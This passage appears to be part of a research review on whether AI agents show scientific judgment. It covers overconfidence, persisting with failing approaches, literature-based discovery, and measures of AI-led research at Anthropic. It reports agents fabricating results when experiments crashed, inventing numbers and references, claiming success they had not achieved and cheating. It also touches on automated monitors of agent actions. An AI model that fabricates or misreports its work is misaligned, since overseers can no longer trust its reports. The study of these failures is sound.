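Opus 5 thus led at judging arguments in the same month that it scored 51% at predicting which proposals safety researchers would prefer. A careful reader can find the flaw in an argument against a position because most of the argument is on the page. Judging a proposal also requires knowing what others have already tried and estimating what anyone would do differently if the project succeeded.

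## Recognising a failing approach and reporting results honestly

After an experiment, a researcher has to decide what it shows, whether to carry on and how much to claim. Agents mainly go wrong here by persisting with an approach despite evidence against it, mistaking noise or a bug for a finding, or claiming more than their results show.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the fault in a simulated network of 20 genes. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but 14 experiments later the agent still blamed G008.

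The same study shows models mistaking noise for evidence. Sometimes two explanations predicted readings so close together that measurement noise hid the difference. The models should have called the result inconclusive, but they usually picked the explanation whose prediction was numerically closer to it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overclaimed. Its task was to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The researcher who reviewed the agent's paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

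### The first systems to write whole papers

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers for about $15 each. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested it on a problem from their own field, reducing the energy that recommendation algorithms use. They first had to give it working code and two example ideas. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and several of its papers contained invented numbers. One experiment meant to save energy used more computing power, and the system reported a gain in accuracy instead.

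That was a small trial with GPT-4o, but a larger sample looks no better. *FARS* (2026), written by the developers of a rival system, reports that an automated reviewer gave 71 of The AI Scientist's papers an average of 2.29 out of 10, with none reaching the acceptance threshold of 6. However, a second version of The AI Scientist got one of three papers past human reviewers at a conference workshop in 2025.

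*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research topics from machine learning workshops and had Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments on ten. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs show that when the code crashed or software was missing, the agent generated plausible numbers and carried on, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Human reviewers, who mostly read only the papers, caught some of these cases because the numbers looked unrealistic, but an AI judge that also inspected the code and logs caught more.

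### Confidence in failed work

An agent that expects to succeed has little reason to change course. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve short coding tasks, and every model overestimated its chances of success. On longer tasks, the researchers asked again after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

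They also offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model would fail about half. After some failures, several models declined more contracts and earned more. But every model still predicted success more than half the time. Their choices made sense given their predictions, so their bad choices came from overconfidence.

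In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model judge finished work on 100 harder programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted that 73% of its solutions would work, but only 35% did. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The predictions also barely distinguished working solutions from broken ones. Given one of each, the models would have rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction would correct the general optimism but not this second problem.

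### Polished papers with weak experiments

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write complete papers on 13 computer science topics, three times each. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

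That reviewer is a poor judge, however. Its average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differ by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers differ by 1.52. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the three agents review all 117 papers again with access to the code and logs, and average scores fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points. Two of the human authors then compared every paper with its files. They found fabricated results, underpowered experiments (too small to support a conclusion) and work that departed from its own plan, for instance by leaving out a planned comparison. The table shows the share of each agent's 39 papers with each problem:

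| Agent | Paper contradicts its files | False references | Underpowered | Departs from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Codex was the most honest, partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. Claude Code ran fuller experiments but sometimes invented results when they failed. An experiment too small to show anything is still poor research, even when reported honestly, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. More computing power didn't help. When Codex repeated the eight GPU-heavy topics on much better hardware, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

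### Giving up too early, then not at all

Agents could avoid some bad experiments by rejecting unsound plans before running them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) took 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that conference reviewers had considered unsound. Because those reviewers had seen the results, researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without them. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

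Stricter instructions mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, wrong approvals fell to 20%, but the models recognised only 36% of sound proposals, down from 92%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. It could spot gross flaws, though. When the team altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

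Once work has started, agents often ignore what they find. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model across eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A language model labelled the records, so the exact rates are uncertain.

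Kirgis and colleagues studied two longer projects in more detail. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

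The agents dropped promising ideas too early and then clung to weak ones. The agent working on data changes considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on mostly artificial data. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each agent had a reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

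Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that the project had failed. But a run on the data question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems.

The agents' honesty was better than their judgment. Kirgis et al. found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a stronger conclusion, although 7 of 11 colleagues had predicted cherry-picking or similar abuses of statistics before the runs. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

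### Missing ability or misplaced rewards

These failures may occur because models are unable to interpret the evidence, or because they interpret it correctly but continue anyway, having been rewarded in training for finished, positive-looking work. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspect the second cause, since their agent seemed to prioritise completing a paper over making it correct. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a similar explanation for an agent that almost always reported success on business tasks, whether or not it had succeeded. Coding agents train on tasks where passing tests and error-free code count as success, so they may learn to treat code that runs as a completed task.

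The cleanest test would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for finished papers and the other for accurate reports, including reports of failure. None of these studies did that. A weaker test is whether models catch the same errors when they review someone else's work or answer a direct question. If they do, they have the ability but something else stops them from using it.

Models often misreport things they can judge correctly when asked directly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions that were first studied in a set of newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It tended to make the questions sound partly answered and to overstate what related papers had established. A reward for positive-looking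 work doesn't obviously explain this error, since the error makes new research sound less original.

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers also raised most of the experts' main criticisms. One made the same objection as the human expert, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that nothing would work. But the reviewers listed serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

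*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) distinguishes more directly between noticing a problem and acting on it. Its experiments removed or reversed the evidence behind the correct answers to data analysis tasks. Agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer.

Gogleva and colleagues' gene networks provide the best evidence of missing ability. Seven models could run enough experiments to test every gene, and the cause was identifiable in 53 of the 60 networks. When experiments could distinguish between rival explanations, agents ran at least one that could rule out a rival in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They were much better at repairing the network than at explaining it. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. An alignment researcher who scored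 only the repairs would miss the wrong diagnoses, and a fix that hides a symptom may stop working in new conditions.

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of finished sessions. When the records included two rival explanations and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. In most of these records the models had no work of their own to defend, so the drop suggests that they struggle to work out what an explanation implies.

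Overconfidence doesn't seem to come mainly from models favouring their own work either. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 Codex favoured its own solutions, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's, and both were overconfident whoever had written the code. Ho and colleagues found that a Qwen model approved unsound proposals about as readily before instruction tuning as after it, so that training is unlikely to be the main reason it approves them.

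The evidence suggests that these failures have different causes. When a model overclaims, it often has the right judgment but doesn't use it. Models persist with failing approaches at least partly because they don't work out what the evidence implies. It is less clear why they fail to recognise noise. Models gave the right answer on only 30% to 53% of Gogleva and colleagues' inconclusive results, which could reflect poor statistical judgment or a learned habit of always picking an answer.

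### Checks that work

When a model already has the judgment, a separate check can help its answers show it. Zyskind assembled answers from the model's direct judgment and individual checks of the papers it cited. With this method, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open rose from 8% to 95%.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, asking a reviewer to find bugs, rather than to confirm that the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on broken solutions than on working ones, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell equally on both, so it became more cautious without getting better at spotting failures. Access to code exposes fabrication that a paper conceals, but even Zhang and colleagues' code-aware reviewers gave agents credit for honest negative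 results where human reviewers would not.

Written predictions could make it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. In Kanke's study, agents set a threshold before each experiment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of the confidence interval to pass it, not just the central estimate, which is a good guard against noise. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which rarely set such a strict test. But Kanke did not test whether writing thresholds in advance reduces overclaiming. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent state its beliefs and tie every change to a piece of evidence. Agents that only made plans never explicitly revised a belief. The protocol makes mistakes easier to trace, but not necessarily rarer.

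A rule also has to bind the agent. Kirgis and colleagues barred their agents from writing a paper during the first 48 hours, unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. This exception greatly weakened the rule, as shown by the agent that stopped exploring after five hours.

Experimental design may also matter. Gogleva and colleagues' agents found the right fault 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component, but only 4% of the time when they had done only one of these. Part of the difference may be because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly.

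### Progress in newer models

Fabrication seems to have become rarer, although the tasks and definitions differ between studies, so the trend is only rough. Fabrication affected eight of ten projects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. With Claude Opus 4.6, 31% of papers contradicted their files, and Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in the two final papers by Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions on TasteVal, but Anthropic's automated alignment researchers still cheated in a small share of their attempts.

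Progress on the other failures is less clear. Claude Fable 5.1, unlike the best human experts, rarely checked for noise on TasteVal. Barkan and colleagues found that newer models were mostly no better at predicting their own success, except for Claude models on short tasks. Zyskind compared 22 models and found that the more capable ones judged research questions more accurately, but their reports also differed more from their judgments. The most detailed evidence on persistence still comes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

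## Breadth of knowledge as an early advantage

Some of what looks like good judgment is knowledge of what people have tried, how often different kinds of ideas work, and which methods other fields use. A researcher may turn down a project because they remember three groups that tried it and failed, or get past an obstacle by borrowing a tool from another field. A language model has read far more than any person, so it might acquire this part of judgment early, even if the rest comes last.

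Two earlier results support this argument. Models beat neuroscientists on BrainBench by absorbing patterns from a huge literature, and most strong submissions on TasteVal combined other people's published techniques. But on BrainBench a model only has to recognise a likely result. Finding a new one in the literature is harder, although people worked out a method for it long before language models existed.

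### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical practice, showed that published papers can jointly imply a treatment that none of them mentions. His subject was Raynaud's disease, in which the blood supply to the fingers and toes shuts down, usually in the cold. Swanson's method connects two topics, A and C, through a third topic, B, that appears in both literatures. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for such searches, describes how he did it:

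1. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff.
2. These reports suggested properties of the blood as the linking topic.
3. He then searched the literature on blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
4. Some of these articles reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
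5. If fish oil corrects what is abnormal in these patients' blood, it might relieve the disease.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* also reports that platelets clump together more readily in people with Raynaud's, and that EPA, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduces the clumping. None of this proves that fish oil works. For example, the thick blood might be a side effect of the disease, in which case thinning it would not help. But these links gave doctors a specific treatment to test.

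Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for pairs of literatures with no articles in common, whose researchers were unaware of one another. He found a link between magnesium and migraine the same way.

A program can easily list links like these, but telling which ones deserve a trial is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by how many connections it shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th, and on the equivalent list for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more elaborate statistical measure put both lower still. These programs only counted connections, but a language model can also read the papers and assess the reasoning.

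### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system of language model agents that reviews scientific papers and proposes drugs to treat a disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted it with the name of one disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. It chose to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers on that subject and proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs.

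People tested the top five on cells in the laboratory, and a compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of test particles. Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a related drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues say that the human analysis also corrected for background signal but that this made little difference, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

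The discovery went only slightly beyond published work. Other researchers had proposed drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease, and Robin's search found a single paper showing that Y-27632 has this effect on human eye cells. A specialist could easily have missed that paper, so the discovery is a good example of the value of wide reading.

Google's Co-Scientist also uses a team of agents. They propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and revise the best. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The table shows who made each decision in the first round of the two projects:

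| Decision | Robin, eye disease | Co-Scientist, leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People |
| Laboratory test | Robin, though people changed the test particles | People, partly on the system's advice |
| Candidate drugs | Robin proposed and ranked 30 | The system ranked the candidates and people saw the top 30 |
| Drugs to test | People took Robin's top five | Oncologists picked five of the 30 |
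| Laboratory work | People | People |
| Analysis | Robin, with a human check | People |

Robin's ranking also reflected some human taste. Experts had compared pairs of its hypotheses, and another model turned their choices into instructions for the model that did the ranking. On average, 7.25 of the ranking model's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When it was shown the same pair again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but this consistency doesn't show that its choices were right.

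Three of the five leukaemia drugs inhibited the cancer cells. That hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many other drugs would have done the same, or how much the oncologists' selection helped. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a clinical trial in patients with advanced leukaemia.

In a second run, Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a control line of non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the control cells first.

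The system also proposed targets for treating liver scarring. Experts chose three of them, and drugs aimed at two reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In a third project, microbiologists asked how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses to get into new hosts. This is the most impressive result, but the microbiologists had supplied a question they knew had an interesting answer.

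Experts did not find Co-Scientist's ideas much better than those of ordinary models. They ranked the output of four systems on 11 problems, and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. If all four systems were equally good, each would average 2.5.

### Why had models made so few connections?

If wide reading is such an advantage, models should have made many discoveries like Swanson's as soon as they had read the literature. Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection in a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asked why models that had memorised most of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

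Amodei replied that the models knew enough but were not yet skilled enough to put the pieces together, and admitted he had no full answer. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) recalls another reply from 2023, that models had probably made such connections but "we just haven't asked them". According to the post, by February 2025 this was less clearly true, and Patel had still not heard a good answer.

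Two more replies came later that year, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share a root until someone points it out. There are too many possible combinations to check, so a discoverer needs good rules of thumb for which ones to try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out that nobody had trained models to make such connections. Training a model to predict text does little to reward finding links that nobody has written down.

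Patel gave the link between magnesium and migraine as an example of what a person could do. But Swanson found that link by deliberately searching through two literatures, which supports Alexander's view that having the facts in memory is not enough.

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed another explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People's minds keep working when they have nothing particular to do, and sometimes an idle thought joins two distant memories. A language model runs only when someone gives it a task, and it usually does not learn from what it has just thought. Branwen suggests adding a background process:

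1. The system picks two facts at random from a large store.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system adds the best results to the store, where they can form new pairs.

A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, almost all of which would be useless. Branwen guesses that the process might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. It would also depend on the second model's ability to recognise a valuable idea. Fish oil's rank of 1,025th suggests that the difficulty of recognising such ideas could be the main obstacle, more than a shortage of connections.

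### The discoveries of 2026

AI has since met the objection in its original form with a result in mathematics. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 conversation with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel accepted that AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about distances between points in a plane, was the kind of connection sought in the original question. Patel then asked what the next benchmark should be and admitted to "totally moving the goalpost". By November, Patel was describing such discoveries as routine in mathematics, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

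In these cases, people had posed a precise problem and a proof could show whether the connection held. The models evidently did not need to daydream once they had a problem to work on. Branwen's explanation may still apply to connections that nobody thinks to ask for. Patel first expected the discoveries in medicine. The evidence there from Robin and Co-Scientist comes from cells and lab-grown tissue, and only trials in patients can show whether the treatments work.

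Sanderson suggested that models may miss connections between distant fields, even when they know both, because they reason one step at a time. Each step tends to follow from what the model has already written, so a link to a remote field is an unlikely next step. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can reward such a link when it leads to a correct answer, but open-ended research offers few such rewards.

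### Wide reading, similar ideas

Sanderson's account would also explain why models with such broad knowledge produce such similar ideas. Zhong and colleagues report that Jiang et al. (2025) and Wenger and Kenett (2025) found strong similarity both among a single model's outputs and between those of different models. In the Stanford study of research ideas, most of the agent's ideas were duplicates.

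Zhong and colleagues also measured variety directly in IdeaTaste. A group of proposals scored high if its members rarely shared a problem, motivation, approach or plan with similar proposals in the group. The human papers used for comparison scored 84% to 88%, depending on the field. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given only a general description of each field, scored 13% to 19%.

The ideas were sometimes narrow despite broad reading. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had assigned topics and could see proposals from earlier rounds, it cited a wider spread of work than the human papers did in all four fields. On research about automating science, its citations scored 27% for diversity, against 22% for people, but its ideas scored only 65% for variety, against 88%. The citation comparison is rough because the human sets contained more papers and so had more chances to cite the same work twice.

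Outside direction helps, as it did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. The same combination of assigned topics and earlier proposals raised Gemini's variety to between 52% and 63%. A laboratory that runs a thousand copies of one model will get far fewer than a thousand different ideas unless something makes the copies work on different things. A program could do this by assigning topics at random, so it doesn't require a person with good taste.

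### What the literature leaves out

Breadth helps most with the parts of judgment that rest on published facts. A model with broad knowledge can find earlier work, as Robin did when it found the single paper on eye cells. It can also estimate how often a kind of idea succeeds and identify similar problems that other fields have solved. In the invented probe project, such a model could have warned the leader at the start that probes often fail on data unlike their training examples.

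Researchers mostly write up what worked, so a model that learns success rates from papers will tend to be too optimistic. If a team tried a probe on summaries, failed and published nothing, that failure would be missing from the model's training data. Laboratories could correct this by giving models records of failed experiments, but each laboratory has only its own records.

Most papers also leave out practical know-how. Robin proposed feeding the eye cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the laboratory used beads because they were available. Robin doesn't yet write protocols precise enough to follow in the laboratory, and its data analysis relies heavily on instructions from experts. In the 2023 interview, Amodei described this kind of knowledge in biology, such as recognising from a failed procedure that the temperature was too low.

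Reading helps least with seeing what a field needs next. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Even experts find such questions hard to recognise. Sanderson's example is Évariste Galois, whose work on equations in the early nineteenth century led to group theory, now a basic tool of physics and cryptography. The mathematicians of the time rejected his papers. Joseph Liouville published them only in 1846, 14 years after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan's treatise turned the ideas into a recognisable theory only in 1870. A model trained on the mathematics of the 1830s, and on what its leading figures thought of it, might well have rejected the papers too.

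## Which research tasks laboratories hand to AI

AI companies save time and money by giving AI the research tasks it can do well enough, so their choices are evidence of what it can do outside tests. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about their work and which parts of it AI might take over. They described their work as planning research and forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing and running code, and analysing results. They expected AI to take over engineering first, especially writing and debugging code.

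Anthropic's June 2026 essay divides the making of a new model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). By then Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. This was the first bottleneck the company reported, and it came well before any shortage of good research ideas.

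### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three public measures of this shift: how much AI research and development AI does itself, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure, an automation index, uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. In between, AI assists people, collaborates with them or leads. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

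A Chinese technology site describes the procedure in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
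4. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none with full autonomy, so it collaborated without leading on more than 64%.

The two ends of the scale probably correspond to engineering and research. Staff have described early signs of autonomous work in some parts of model training, and the June essay names choosing problems and judging results as the things people still do better. But the percentages can't show how much judgment Claude has taken over, because they depend on how the company counts tasks. In the invented probe project, agents could have led the work of searching the literature, writing two thousand coding tasks, training the probe and drawing the graphs. The leader would still have chosen the question, added the missing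 comparison and stopped the project. Counted by task, AI would have led most of the project, even though the leader made all the decisions that determined its value.

The index may also miss some judgment. A decision to abandon an approach can take ten minutes of conversation and leave one message in the records, while the work before it leaves weeks of entries.

Another weakness is that the rater is also Claude. It is a separate copy, so it doesn't grade its own answer, but both copies may tend to overrate what Claude contributes. If this bias was as strong in February as in August, it would inflate the 26%, but most of the rise would still be real.

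*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd that extends that trend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) In Todd's calculation, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter were. If judgment is the last skill AI acquires, the index should rise more slowly once little else remains. Later readings will test this, provided Anthropic also publishes which tasks are left.

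Even the supervision that people keep is partly automated. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but at this volume a person could read very little of the agents' activity.

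### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence redacted

An outside group, METR, has since examined whether this delegation speeds up progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

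Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. "Well-specified tasks" describes what the finished models can do, not the research that produced them. The estimate therefore measures the pace of progress, and people with excellent judgment and very fast assistants could have achieved that pace.

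The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

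Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

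Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

### Was judgment holding progress back?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This seems to count against the idea that a shortage of human judgment will soon limit the gains from faster execution. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't tell how METR treated judgment or whether METR considered it separately.

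According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that staff once left some ideas untested because coding each one took a day or two, and that they now test far more. This suggests that faster execution can reduce the need for judgment, since a good first guess matters less when ideas are quick to test, as in Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers. But the team also has more results to interpret.

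More trials may not produce more good ideas, however. A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa described testing more product ideas more quickly but finding good ones "about as often as before". That would happen if people already tried their best ideas first and the additional ones were worse.

The same discussion includes a calculation in which coding takes half of everyone's time, other work takes the other half, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, staff could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, producing twice as much code. So if a company's code output rises much more than twofold, one of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the other work has also sped up, or people are writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort, but these explanations can't be told apart by counting code.

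Staff estimates of their own productivity are also hard to convert into progress. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. METR considered this very loose evidence. Taking the number at face value for a moment, Amdahl's law gives the share of the original work that AI would have left unchanged if overall progress only doubled:

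*j* + (1 − *j*)/12 = 1/2, so *j* = 5/11, or about 45%

If progress had become 1.3 times as fast, the share would be 75%, and if it had tripled, 27%. If people were only four times faster and progress doubled, it would be 33%. The calculation is rough because it treats benchmark gains as a measure of research completed, but it shows that a large part of the process may have sped up very little. That part includes both judgment and waiting for GPUs and training runs, which the public figures don't separate.

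The relation between faster staff and faster progress is in dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, which would imply a gain of around 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that estimate. Its author thinks that speeding up people's work about five times would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. A 12-fold gain would be far too little to double progress on Anthropic's figure, but on either of the lower figures it should have more than doubled progress, so the employees in the Slack polls would probably have overestimated their gains.

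According to IT之家, Anthropic has observed that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models does. If this means alignment researchers spend less time waiting for hardware, faster execution would at first help them more than it helps researchers training frontier models, and judgment would make up more of the work that remained.

### Companies describing themselves

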